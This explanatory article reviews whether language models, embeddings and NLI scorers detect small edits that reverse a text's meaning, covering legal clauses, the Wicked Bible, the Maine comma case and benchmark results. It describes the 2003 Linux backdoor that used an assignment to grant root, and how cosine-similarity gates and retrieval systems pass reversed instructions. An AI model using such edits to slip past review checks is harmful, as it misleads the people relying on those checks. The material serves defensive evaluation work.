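# Can language models detect small edits that reverse a document's meaning?

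## What is a meaning-reversing edit, and what does detecting one involve?

A meaning-reversing edit, or reversing edit for short, changes one or a few words or symbols so that a passage requires, permits, asserts or does the opposite of what it did before. These edits do the most damage in texts that people or machines follow exactly, such as statutes, contracts and computer programs. Some are mistakes by a printer or drafter, and some are deliberate. Lawyers and programmers increasingly use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check these texts, so it matters whether the models can detect reversing edits.

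Changing "must" to "may" in the clause "The insurer must pay the claim within thirty days" turns the policyholder's right to payment into the insurer's choice. The sentence is still grammatical, still sounds like an insurance policy, and looks almost the same. One simple measure of this similarity is token Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Each version of the clause has eight distinct words, counting "the" once. They share seven, and "must" and "may" bring the total to nine, so the overlap is 7/9, or about 0.78.

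In a longer text, the same swap barely changes the overlap. If the original has 200 distinct words, with "must" occurring once and "may" not at all, the two versions share 199 of 201 distinct words, an overlap of 0.99. A full-length contract usually contains both words many times, so replacing one "must" with "may" leaves the two sets of distinct words identical, with an overlap of exactly 1.

In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) made 373 such edits to French sentences from two Quebec statutes. The overlap between original and edited sentences averaged 0.93, and no pair fell below 0.75. Baral discarded edits that left a grammatical flaw, because a checker could find those sentences from the flaw alone.

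### Kinds of reversing edit

The table gives one invented legal example of each common kind.

| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The tenant may not sublet the flat. | The tenant may sublet the flat. |
| Modal verb | The insurer must pay the claim. | The insurer may pay the claim. |
| Quantifier | The policy covers all drivers in the household. | The policy covers some drivers in the household. |
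| Party swap | The seller bears the cost of repairs. | The buyer bears the cost of repairs. |
| And/or | The bank may end the loan if the borrower misses a payment and ignores a reminder. | The bank may end the loan if the borrower misses a payment or ignores a reminder. |
| Before/after | The buyer may withdraw before delivery. | The buyer may withdraw after delivery. |
| Amount | The supplier's liability may not exceed $1,000,000. | The supplier's liability may not exceed $100,000. |
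| Exception | The policy covers water damage. | The policy covers water damage, except from floods. |

These edits reverse meaning in different senses. Deleting "not" clearly reverses the meaning by turning a ban into a permission. Changing "must" to "may" is a reversal only because of the drafting convention that "may" confers a discretion; in strict logic, anyone who must pay also may pay. A changed amount reverses the outcome only in some cases. With the lower cap in the table, a customer who loses $500,000 is far worse off, while one who loses $50,000 is unaffected. Baral deals with part of this by sorting edits into two tiers. The upper tier contains changes of modal verb, party, negation, amount, quantifier and time order, which Baral treats as unambiguous changes to who is bound, what is covered or how much. The lower tier contains swaps of "and" and "or". Baral assigns edits to these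 tiers by definition. No lawyers rated the individual edits, and Baral concedes that a small expert study would make the labels stronger.

Similar edits are possible in program code. Changing `age >= 18` to `age < 18` admits exactly the people the check was meant to exclude. Changing `has_password and is_staff` to `has_password or is_staff` admits anyone who meets either condition. Changing the default `require_login = True` to `require_login = False` leaves a system open unless someone changes the setting. Some of these faults are common enough to have standard names. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, has entries for code that sets a value where the programmer meant to compare two values (MITRE's *Assigning instead of Comparing*) and for defaults that are unsafe until an administrator changes them (MITRE's *Initialization of a Resource with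 an Insecure Default*).

### Three documented cases

The best-known reversing edit in English is a printer's error in a Bible issued in 1631 by the King's Printers, Robert Barker and Martin Lucas. The seventh commandment was missing its "not" and read "Thou shalt commit adultery". Jones, in *The Wicked Bible*, corrects several legends about this "Wicked Bible". The case went to the court of High Commission, not Star Chamber, the court did not order all the copies destroyed, and there is very little evidence that a rival sabotaged the text. Stedman, in *The Court of High Commission*, says the printers were fined £300, which the court later forgave, and describes a dropped "not" as a common printing error of the time.

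The surviving copies show how easily readers can miss such an error. The book dealer Henry Stevens, who announced the first known copy in 1855, found that he already had a second in stock. Another copy, in Rome, had been on Google Books since 2013, and Jones reports that nobody spotted the missing word until February 2023. Most readers could have corrected the verse from memory if they had looked at it closely.

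The outcome of *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a case in the First Circuit, the US federal appeals court that covers Maine, depended on a missing comma. State law exempted certain food work from overtime pay, in a list that ended "packing for shipment or distribution of" perishable foods and other goods. A dairy's delivery drivers distributed food but did not pack it. Because the law had no comma after "shipment", "distribution" could be read as just another purpose of packing. A comma there would clearly have made distribution a separate exempt activity, and the drivers would have had no claim.

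The judges held only that the exemption was ambiguous, although people often cite the case as an example of a comma that reversed a law. Maine courts must read ambiguous wage laws in the way that furthers their protective purpose, so the drivers' narrower reading won. A magistrate judge and a district judge had both read the same words in the dairy's favour. Nobody had edited the text, since Maine's drafting manual told drafters to leave that comma out. Later in 2017, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Update the Statutes Governing the Bureau of Labor Standards* put semicolons between the items in the exemption's list and changed "distribution" to "distributing", making it a separate item. The case matters for tests of AI reviewers because some small edits produce text that competent readers interpret differently, and a test item built on such an edit has no agreed right answer.

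The third case was deliberate. In November 2003 somebody tampered with a server that held a public copy of the source code of the Linux operating system. The intruder added two lines, and the attack depended on one missing character, though popular accounts describe a one-character change. Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines looked like a harmless check that would return an error when a program called a certain function with a forbidden combination of options. The condition ended in `current->uid = 0`. In the programming language C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one. The code therefore made the program user number 0, the "root" account with unlimited power over the machine, instead of testing whether it was already running as root. The assignment also yields zero, which C treats as false, so the program received no error and carried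 on as root.

A routine automatic check flagged the file before anyone noticed the change by reading the code. The check ran at Larry McVoy's company, which produced the public copy from the master version. In the first announcement, *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) called the matter "not a big deal". He explained that evening that the check computed checksums (short numerical fingerprints of files) for the public copy and the company's own copy, and sent an email if they differed. When another developer asked what had changed, McVoy posted a diff, an automatically generated list of the lines that differ between two versions. Some twenty minutes later, a reader of the mailing list remarked that the new lines looked like an attempt at a backdoor, and McVoy replied that he had missed that.

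### Four different tasks

McVoy's system found the change within a day, but McVoy looked at it and didn't see what it did. Finding an edit and understanding it are separate tasks, and the question "can AI detect a reversing edit?" combines at least four tasks.

One way to test detection is to give a model two versions of a text and have it score how similar they are. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) gave seven models this task in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They note that it differs from the usual search for a hidden fact because the model is shown the altered sentence and only has to judge how much the change matters. When the texts were a single sentence and the same sentence with "not" inserted, average scores ranged from 18 out of 100 for some models to 52 for another. It is hard to call either score wrong, because a sentence and its negation share a subject but contradict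 each other, and the scorer has to decide which matters more. A model may therefore give a high score even though it noticed the edit, or a low score without being able to name the word that changed.

A model needs only the edited version to answer questions about it correctly. Given the clause with "may", it should answer that the insurer has no duty to pay within thirty days. A model that answers "yes, within thirty days" has probably relied on what insurance policies normally provide. But a model that answers correctly has not detected the edit either, because it has only read an ordinary clause that grants a discretion, with no evidence that the wording was ever different.

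Finding the change is much easier for a reviewer who also has an original known to be unaltered. Ordinary software can then list every difference without understanding language, as the Linux check did. The reviewer still has to tell the one difference that matters from a hundred corrected typos and renumbered paragraphs.

Without a trusted original, a reviewer has to infer that something is wrong from the altered document and general knowledge. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in thousands of real contracts. The two main categories were flaws that contradict another part of the same contract and flaws that conflict with the law, and a reviewer might use either kind of conflict as evidence. For example, "The insurer may pay the claim" becomes suspicious if a later clause sets a penalty for late payment, or if a statute obliges insurers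 to pay. If neither is true, the altered clause is one that somebody could have agreed to, and neither a person nor a model could tell from the document that payment had once been a duty.

Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. A checksum can reliably detect that a document has changed, but it can't identify which words changed or whether the meaning did. A lawyer who can explain the word "may" correctly might still sign the altered policy if they never saw the first draft. Similarly, a language model's good results on questions about negation do not show that it would find a reversed clause in a sixty-page agreement.

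### How to count successes

For the two tasks of finding a change, researchers usually give a reviewer a mixture of altered and unaltered documents and count how many of each the reviewer flags. Recall is the share of altered documents flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered documents flagged. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are altered. Suppose 50 of 100 contracts contain a reversing edit, and a reviewer flags 40 of those and 5 of the other 50. Recall is 40/50, or 0.80, the false-alarm rate is 5/50, or 0.10, and precision is 40/45, or 0.89.

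Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends on how common altered documents are. If the same reviewer checked 1,000 contracts of which only 10 were altered, we would expect 8 correct flags and 99 false ones. Precision would drop to about 0.07, even though the reviewer is no worse than before.

Many studies merge precision and recall into one number, the F1 score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, define it as the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

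F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of altered documents flagged, FP the number of clean documents flagged, and FN the number of altered documents missed. The number of clean documents correctly left alone does not appear in the formula at all. That omission has an awkward result. A reviewer who answers "altered" every time, without reading a word, flags all 50 altered contracts and all 50 clean ones, and so scores 100/(100 + 50 + 0), or 0.67.

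| Reviewer (50 of 100 contracts altered) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 40 altered and 5 clean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Always answers "altered" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Flags 20 altered and no clean | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reviewer in the third row never raises a false alarm but still scores below the one who flags every contract without reading it. If a share *b* of the documents is altered, always answering "altered" gives an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), so the score to beat depends on the make-up of the test. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximises expected F1 for a classifier with no information. They also note that F1 is asymmetric. The reviewer who flags everything would score zero on finding the *unaltered* contracts. A test built from matched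 pairs removes the reward for a constant answer if it gives credit only for both flagging the altered text and clearing its unaltered version.

In one test, a real model appears to have answered "yes" for almost every contract, altered or not. Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave several models original and altered contracts and asked them to answer only yes or no on whether each contained a discrepancy. Where the planted flaw was an ambiguity that conflicted with the law, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, had a recall of 91.8% on one of the two contract collections. Its precision was 48.7% and its accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, was 48.1%. Those figures imply that about half the contracts were altered and that the model flagged roughly 95% of the clean ones. Its F1 was 63.7%, while always answering "yes" would have scored about 66%. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash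 had a slightly higher accuracy, 51.2%, but a lower F1, 60.8%.

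## Do similarity scores register a reversed clause?

Scoring similarity is the easiest of the four tasks to automate. A program scores how similar two texts are, and a person or another program acts on the score, for instance by accepting a rewritten clause that scores above 0.95 against the original. Scores from two common methods, embedding similarity and BERTScore, barely change when an edit reverses a clause. Scores from a third, which uses natural language inference, change sharply in a test on legal text but less reliably elsewhere. Prompted language models fall in between, and their scores depend heavily on how the prompt defines similarity.

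### How the scores work

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, set out a widely used recipe. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the program averages these into one vector for the whole sentence. It processes the second sentence separately in the same way. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors, *a* and *b*:

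cosine = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths, so only direction matters. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. The main advantage of comparing embeddings this way is speed. On 2019 hardware, Reimers and Gurevych needed about 65 hours to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences with a model that reads both sentences of every pair together, but only about five seconds with embeddings.

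Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to grade machine translation and give credit for correct paraphrases, so that "consumers prefer imported cars" scores well against "people like foreign cars". It keeps the token vectors separate instead of averaging them. For each token in the original, it finds the most similar token in the other text, again by cosine, and averages these best-match scores. It then repeats the process in the other direction and combines the two averages with the F1 formula.

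Suppose an edit changes "must" to "may" in "The insurer must pay the claim within thirty days". The other eight words match almost perfectly. If "must" matches "may" at 0.80 (an invented but plausible figure), the average is 8.8/9, or 0.98. In a thirty-word sentence, the same swap gives 29.8/30, or 0.99. BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight, on the theory that they carry more information. In a contract, that would make the edit harder to detect, because "must", "may" and "not" are among the most common words.

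Because of this arithmetic, both methods tend to behave much like a count of shared words, but they don't have to. A word's vector depends on the words around it, so changing "must" to "may" could also shift the vectors for "insurer" and "pay". The embedding may contain information about the change even if the cosine barely moves.

Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, found this pattern for sentiment in eleven embedding models. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings could tell positive from negative film-review sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy, but the average cosine between two sentences of the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two of opposite sentiment. In the four models for which the paper gives a figure, the direction that separates positive from negative accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation among embeddings,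 and the cosine sums over all directions. Naser Moghadasi suggests that this happens because training typically rewards a model for placing texts on the same topic close together, such as "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful".

The study covers sentiment rather than legal duties, and its margins are small partly because cosine scores fall in a narrow range. Even news topics, which embeddings are supposed to separate, had margins of only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three models tested on them. A fair test has to compare the drop caused by an edit with the range the scores actually span.

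Natural language inference (NLI) classifies the logical relation between two texts instead of scoring their similarity. An NLI model gives three probabilities, which add up to 1: that the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To test whether two texts mean the same thing, a program runs the model in both directions and can use the lower entailment probability as the score. For example, "The policy covers all drivers in the household" entails that it covers some of them, so the model might return 0.95 in that direction. The reverse inference fails and might return 0.03, which would be the pair's score.

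Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, averaged the two directions instead and tested the result on translations. Each test item had a correct reference sentence, a correct paraphrase of it, and a near-copy with an error such as a wrong number or an added "not". On errors that changed the information, two NLI-based scores rated the paraphrase above the near-copy about 92% of the time, while BERTScore did so 61% of the time. But the NLI scores were worse at grading translations in general, with a correlation of about 0.45 with human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.62 for BERTScore.

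### A test on Quebec statutes

Baral built LEXFLIP because existing checks on legal similarity scores were too easy to pass. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, developed a score for whether a simplified French insurance clause keeps its legal meaning. They required such a score to give at least 99% to a sentence paired with itself and at most 1% to two unrelated sentences. Baral objects that an unrelated pair lacks both the shared words and the shared legal meaning of an identical pair, so a program that only counted shared words could pass both checks. LEXFLIP adds 373 edited sentences that keep nearly all the original words but reverse the legal meaning.

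For each sentence *s*, Baral computed a score *m* for three pairs: the sentence with itself, the sentence with its reversed version *s′*, and the sentence with an unrelated sentence *u* from the same statutes. The margin is

margin = (*m*(*s*,*s*) − *m*(*s*,*s′*)) / (*m*(*s*,*s*) − *m*(*s*,*u*)).

A margin of 0 means the reversed sentence scores as high as an identical copy, and 1 means it scores as low as an unrelated sentence. The formula divides by each method's own range, so it doesn't penalize a method whose scores all lie between 0.7 and 1.0.

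BERTScore running on CamemBERTv2, a French language model, gave identical pairs 1.000, reversed pairs 0.982 and unrelated pairs 0.193. Reversing the law therefore lowered the score by 0.018, about 2% of the 0.807 gap between identical and unrelated pairs. The table shows this result with five others. Its last column gives the share of items on which the reversed version scored lower than the identical copy.

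| Scorer | Identical | Reversed | Unrelated | Margin | Reversed scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI (lower of the two directions) | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Token Jaccard overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
| LaBSE embeddings | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 100% |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |
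| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11.3% |

Among the seven embedding and BERTScore methods, LaBSE had the highest margin and BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 had the lowest. All seven reacted less to the reversed clause than a plain count of shared words did. That count falls when "may" replaces "must", whereas these methods score the two words as close substitutes.

The last column can be misleading. The seven methods scored the reversed sentence below the identical one every time, but this doesn't show that they detected the reversal. Almost any change to a sentence takes its score slightly below 1, and a corrected typo might lower it just as much. The LLM judge's average drop is large, but on about one item in seven it scored the reversed clause no lower than a perfect copy.

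Two-way NLI did best by far. Using both directions helped, since each direction alone had a margin of only 0.424 or 0.473. Yet NLI would have failed Beauchemin and colleagues' identical-pair check. The model's average probability that a sentence entails itself was only 0.78, and the score reached 99% on just 1.3% of identical pairs. This defect would cause many false alarms on unchanged text for anyone who set a high pass mark. Baral argues that developers should report the defect but shouldn't reject a method for it, because word-counting methods pass the check automatically.

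The kind of edit also matters. Baral averaged the margins of all thirteen scorers for each type:

| Edit (translated from French) | Items | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting "not" | 21 | 0.333 |
| Before ↔ after | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount × 10 | 21 | 0.256 |
| Must → may | 82 | 0.241 |
| May → must | 111 | 0.167 |
| All → some | 42 | 0.153 |
| And ↔ or | 53 | 0.069 |
| Insurer ↔ insured | 14 | 0.035 |

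These averages combine nine scorers whose scores hardly change with four whose scores do, so they are better for comparing edits than for predicting how a good checker would perform. Swapping the insurer and the insured had the least effect, although it can make the wrong party liable for a loss. That result comes from only 14 items.

### Why the judge gave reversed clauses 6.69 out of ten

Baral's LLM judge, deepseek-chat, scored each pair five times on a ten-point scale. Identical pairs got 10.00 and unrelated pairs 1.06, so the judge was nearly perfect on the two older checks. But clauses with their legal force reversed averaged 6.69, which looks like a score for a passable simplification.

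The scoring instructions explain much of this. Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students rate simplified clauses by choosing a broad band (accurate, imprecise or off-track) and then deducting one point for each legal error. Baral's judge followed a version of that scale. A reversed clause contains only one error, however serious, so a judge that counts errors has little reason to lower its score much. Baral tested this by trying different prompts on the same model. The margin was 0.421 with the original scale and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types. (The judge's main result, 0.370, is lower than both.) Repeating a run changed the margin by only 0.002, so chance doesn't account for the difference. With the simpler prompt, the judge did about as well as two-way NLI. The model could evidently register many of these reversals, but the original scale led it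 to deduct little for them.

Under every version of the prompt, the judge scored changes from "may" to "must" higher than changes from "must" to "may", with averages of 8.02 and 4.72. Baral concludes that the judge responds to how severe a change seems, rather than to whether the two texts are legally equivalent. Another explanation could be that a duty to do something implies permission to do it, so the judge may treat "must" as keeping everything in the original and adding to it. Either way, if someone changed "The policyholder may submit to a medical examination" to "must submit", this judge would probably give the new clause a good score.

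Baral's results suggest that a developer who picks the score that agrees best with human experts could easily end up with one that misses reversals. Law students had rated 297 insurance clauses, and Baral compared each method's scores with their average ratings on test sets of 89 of these. The difference in length between original and simplification had a correlation of 0.641 with the ratings, while none of the embedding, BERTScore or NLI methods did better than 0.482. Simplified clauses often leave things out, the students took off points for omissions, and shorter clauses tend to have more of them. Yet length has the lowest margin in LEXFLIP, since swapping one word for another hardly changes it. The LLM judge had the highest correlation, 0.755, though the students disagreed so much that a single student's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.60 with the average of the other four.

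LEXFLIP has several weaknesses. Its edits come from twelve templates, each applied once per sentence, so a developer could tune a system to them without improving its broader grasp of law. The judge results come from one model. There is no control group of harmless paraphrases, so the test can't show how far NLI scores would drop when the wording changes but the law doesn't. NLI training data is also full of negations, quantifiers and opposites, and Baral acknowledges that the NLI result of 0.670 may reflect familiarity with this form of edit rather than sensitivity to its legal effect.

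### Do better embeddings solve the problem?

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested that worry about NLI on a different kind of text and examined what happens when software acts on embedding scores. Many AI systems include a "gate" that compares two texts by cosine and makes a decision at a fixed cut-off. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, has a filter that discards a document as redundant if its cosine with another reaches 0.95. One system that Frias audited, already in use, had a guard to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The guard was set to raise an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60.

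The similarity guard flagged none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, all far above the cut-off. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, some of which had lower cosines than that reversal.

A better cut-off would not have helped much, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but often replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's test texts, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. Frias measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. Guessing gives 0.5. When reversals kept most of the original wording and restatements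 didn't, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding set-up and task, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement did.

Frias shows that some embeddings carry usable information about reversals, but differences in wording obscure it. When the reversals and the faithful versions had the same word overlap, the two best embedding set-ups reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the set-up in the audited system stayed around chance. Each condition had only ten pairs, labelled by one person, so the exact figures could easily change.

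Other work also finds that the choice of embedding matters. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that one Dutch-language model separated negated sentences from harmlessly altered ones well, while the older FastText method rated the negated sentences as closer to the originals than the harmlessly altered ones. Separation got worse as sentences grew longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Inserting the harmless words "very well" lowered its cosine similarity with the original to 0.96, but negating it lowered the similarity only to 0.98.

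Frias also tried NLI as a replacement for the guard. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set of texts but 0.533, little better than guessing, on a second set written separately. The second set had only 40 items, and the uncertainty range was 0.36 to 0.71. Still, NLI's success on Quebec statutes may not carry over to other documents. Length is another difficulty. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of medical literature search, reports that checking sentence by sentence improved contradiction detection 4.8-fold over giving the NLI model whole documents. A contract checker would therefore have to match up corresponding clauses before it could use NLI well.

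### Scoring whole documents with language models

Modern chatbots can read two whole documents side by side, so they don't need to compress either into a single vector. Aksoy and colleagues tested how seven of them score the similarity between a document and a copy with one altered sentence. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), the much older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

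The experiment tested seven models on three kinds of edit to a sentence: inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or changing a name, place or date. Zero to nine sentences came before the altered sentence and zero to nine came after it, which gives 100 positions and documents of 1 to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came either from the same Wikipedia article or from an unrelated one. Testing every combination gave 4,200 settings, and the models scored at least 100 document pairs in each.

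For all seven models, negation lowered the score most, a changed name or date came next, and swapping "and" and "or" had the smallest effect. This matches the low margin for and/or swaps in LEXFLIP and is a problem for contracts, where such a swap can reverse the outcome. The scores for negation and for and/or swaps differed by 37 points out of 100 for GPT-4o, but by only 5 or 6 for the GPT-5.6 models. Since the negation edit always inserted "not", the scores don't show whether a model responded to the sentence's new meaning or just to that word.

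The position of the altered sentence made little difference to most models' scores. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Gemma, which scored a document up to 5 or 6 points lower on average when the edit came in the first half. In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit, scores were higher when the neighbouring sentences came from an unrelated article, by as much as 9.7 points for Gemma on negations. This is likely because related text gives the altered sentence something to contradict. If an article describes an airport as a major hub, a sentence denying that it is busy stands out. By the same reasoning, a reversed clause that no other part of a contract refers to would probably lower the score less than one that contradicts its neighbours, although the study did not test contracts.

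Length had the clearest effect. Every model's average score rose as documents got longer. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with a single negation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high.

We can't conclude from these scores that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at noticing negations, because Aksoy and colleagues asked for the similarity of the documents as a whole. Their instructions reserved scores of 76 to 100 for documents with the same core idea, information and subject matter. If 18 of 19 sentences, or about 95%, are identical, then 95 is a sensible score, and a person might well give the same one.

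Similarity scores are unreliable as an alarm for reversed clauses. Suppose a law firm sends a revised contract to a lawyer only if it scores below 90. On documents like these, GPT-5.6 Sol would let through 99% of those with a negated sentence. Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because real revisions also contain harmless changes. A 200-sentence contract with one reversed clause has 99.5% of its sentences intact, while one with ten sentences tidied up has 95%. A score based on the share of unchanged text would flag the second contract before the first, even if the reversed clause removed a policyholder's right to payment. The firm could send on every contract that scores below 100, but a diff would do that job more cheaply and with less noise. When the models scored the same single-sentence pair twice, the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the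 model.

Changing the instructions helps only partly. Aksoy and colleagues tried three other prompts with Gemma. Removing the descriptions of the score bands raised the average score for negated documents from 81 to 91. A stricter scale, which reserves its top level for completely equivalent documents, lowered the average to 64, but Gemma still put 75% of the and/or swaps in the top level. The last prompt had Gemma break each document into short factual statements, and a program then counted the matching statements. Gemma broke up the same text differently each time, so even identical documents averaged only 58 out of 100. All these tests used English Wikipedia articles, and the effect of the prompt may differ in other models.

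### Searching a collection that contains altered documents

Many AI systems also use embedding scores to search a collection for documents relevant to a question, then pass the best matches to a language model. If the collection holds both a genuine document and an altered copy, the scores help determine which one the model receives.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, created 63,372 pairs of this kind. They started with six existing collections in which each document supports a specific claim. A language model then rewrote the supporting passage so that the document supported the opposite claim, and left the rest unchanged. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated.

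One study compared two embedding models, Qwen3 and Jina, with BM25, a decades-old method that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rarer words more weight. When the edit changed less than 2% of the document's characters, BM25 scored the original above the altered copy in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% for Qwen3 and 56% for Jina. Across edits of all sizes, the two embedding models scored the original higher in about 50% to 61% of pairs, where 50% is chance, and their scores for the two versions typically differed by about 0.01.

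BM25 only counts words and adjusts for length, so the difference in its scores must come from words that the edit removed or added. Its better result therefore does not mean that it handles negation. The queries named only a topic, and both versions were on that topic, so near-equal scores are defensible here too.

The researchers also added the altered documents to the collections and measured how many of a topic's distinct claims, original and negated, appeared in the top 20 results. That share fell by about 0.15 for BM25 and 0.18 for both embedding models. The embedding models had started higher, so the proportional losses were almost equal, between 21% and 24%. The quality of the pairs is uneven. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged that the new claim contradicted the old one in 90% of cases, the other in 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped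 supporting the original claim. One said it had in 88% of cases, and the other in 58%.

Training on examples of negation improves search, but more for some designs than others. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) used pairs of documents that differ in a negation, with one query matching each document. A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing would score 25%. After training, models that embed each text separately reached about 50%, and models that read the query and document together reached about 75%. Models of the second kind are too slow to run on a whole collection, so search systems normally use them to reorder a short list chosen by a faster method. If the faster method leaves the genuine document off that list, the slower model cannot compare the two versions.

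## Do models understand what a negation changes?

In the similarity tests by Aksoy and colleagues, inserting "not" lowered scores more than any other edit, so models clearly register the word. The evidence is mixed on whether they then answer questions about the negated text correctly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that models gave the same answer with and without "not" in 37% to 71% of cases. Other researchers find that recent models handle negation well. The results differ mainly because the tests use different tasks, and models do better on the tasks that most resemble reading a contract.

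### Earlier failures

Language models before 2025 often treated a sentence and its negation alike. One likely reason is that "good" and "not good" appear in similar contexts, and models learn meaning from context. Lee and colleagues (2025) add in *Thunder-NUBench* that older benchmarks contained few negations that affected the answer, so a model could ignore "not" and still score well. Tests designed around negation exposed the problem. According to *Negation* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025), Kassner and Schütze found in 2020 that models were equally prone to produce a true statement and its false negation, and Truong and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models did hardly any better.

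Vrabcová and colleagues retested the claim about size in four languages. They gave models a short text and two statements that differed only in a negation, such as "A man is eating" and "A man isn't eating", and asked whether each statement followed from the text. Exactly one did, so a model that ignored "not" would give the same answer for both. Depending on the test set, the version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave opposite answers for 49% to 81% of pairs, and the version with 70 billion did so for 79% to 95%. At least some of the older failures therefore seem to have been due to the models' small size.

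### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks: two on factual knowledge, two on reasoning from documents about invented people and places, and two on images. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna then screened the 126,756 resulting pairs for grammar, clarity and whether the negation applied to the whole question, and 105,048 passed. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can add a meaning about time.

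The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They checked whether the model's answer changed when the question was negated and, if it did, whether the new answer was of the right kind. Any city other than Madrid would pass both checks. GPT-5.6 Luna also did this scoring, and on a sample it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 96% of decisions.

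| Model | Original question correct | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
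| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

(Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their figures come from four benchmarks.)

The models rarely produced nonsense. They either gave a sensible alternative or answered as if "not" were absent.

On average, the six open models repeated the original answer after the question was negated more often when they had given that answer a higher probability, though this pattern was stronger in some models than others. One might expect the opposite, because a model that gives Madrid a high probability of being the capital of Spain has the information it needs to rule Madrid out. Each model also had a most common answer to negated questions of a given type. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not some country's capital will have trouble with "What is not the capital of France?". In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model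 changed its answer less often when the original answer was also its most common answer to negated questions of that type.

### How the models process "not"

A language model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and others called neurons process each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next word from the vector of the prompt's last token, so the effect of "not" has to reach that token to change the prediction.

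Yoon and colleagues used activation patching to trace the negation's route through the model. They ran the model on the plain question and on the negated one, and saved the internal numbers from both runs. They then reran one question, replacing a chosen set of numbers with those saved from the other. If the answer moves towards that of the other question, the replaced numbers must carry part of the difference.

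To measure the movement, take *g*, the logarithm of the probability of the alternative answer ("Paris") minus that of the original answer ("Madrid"). The share of the negation's effect that the patch undoes is

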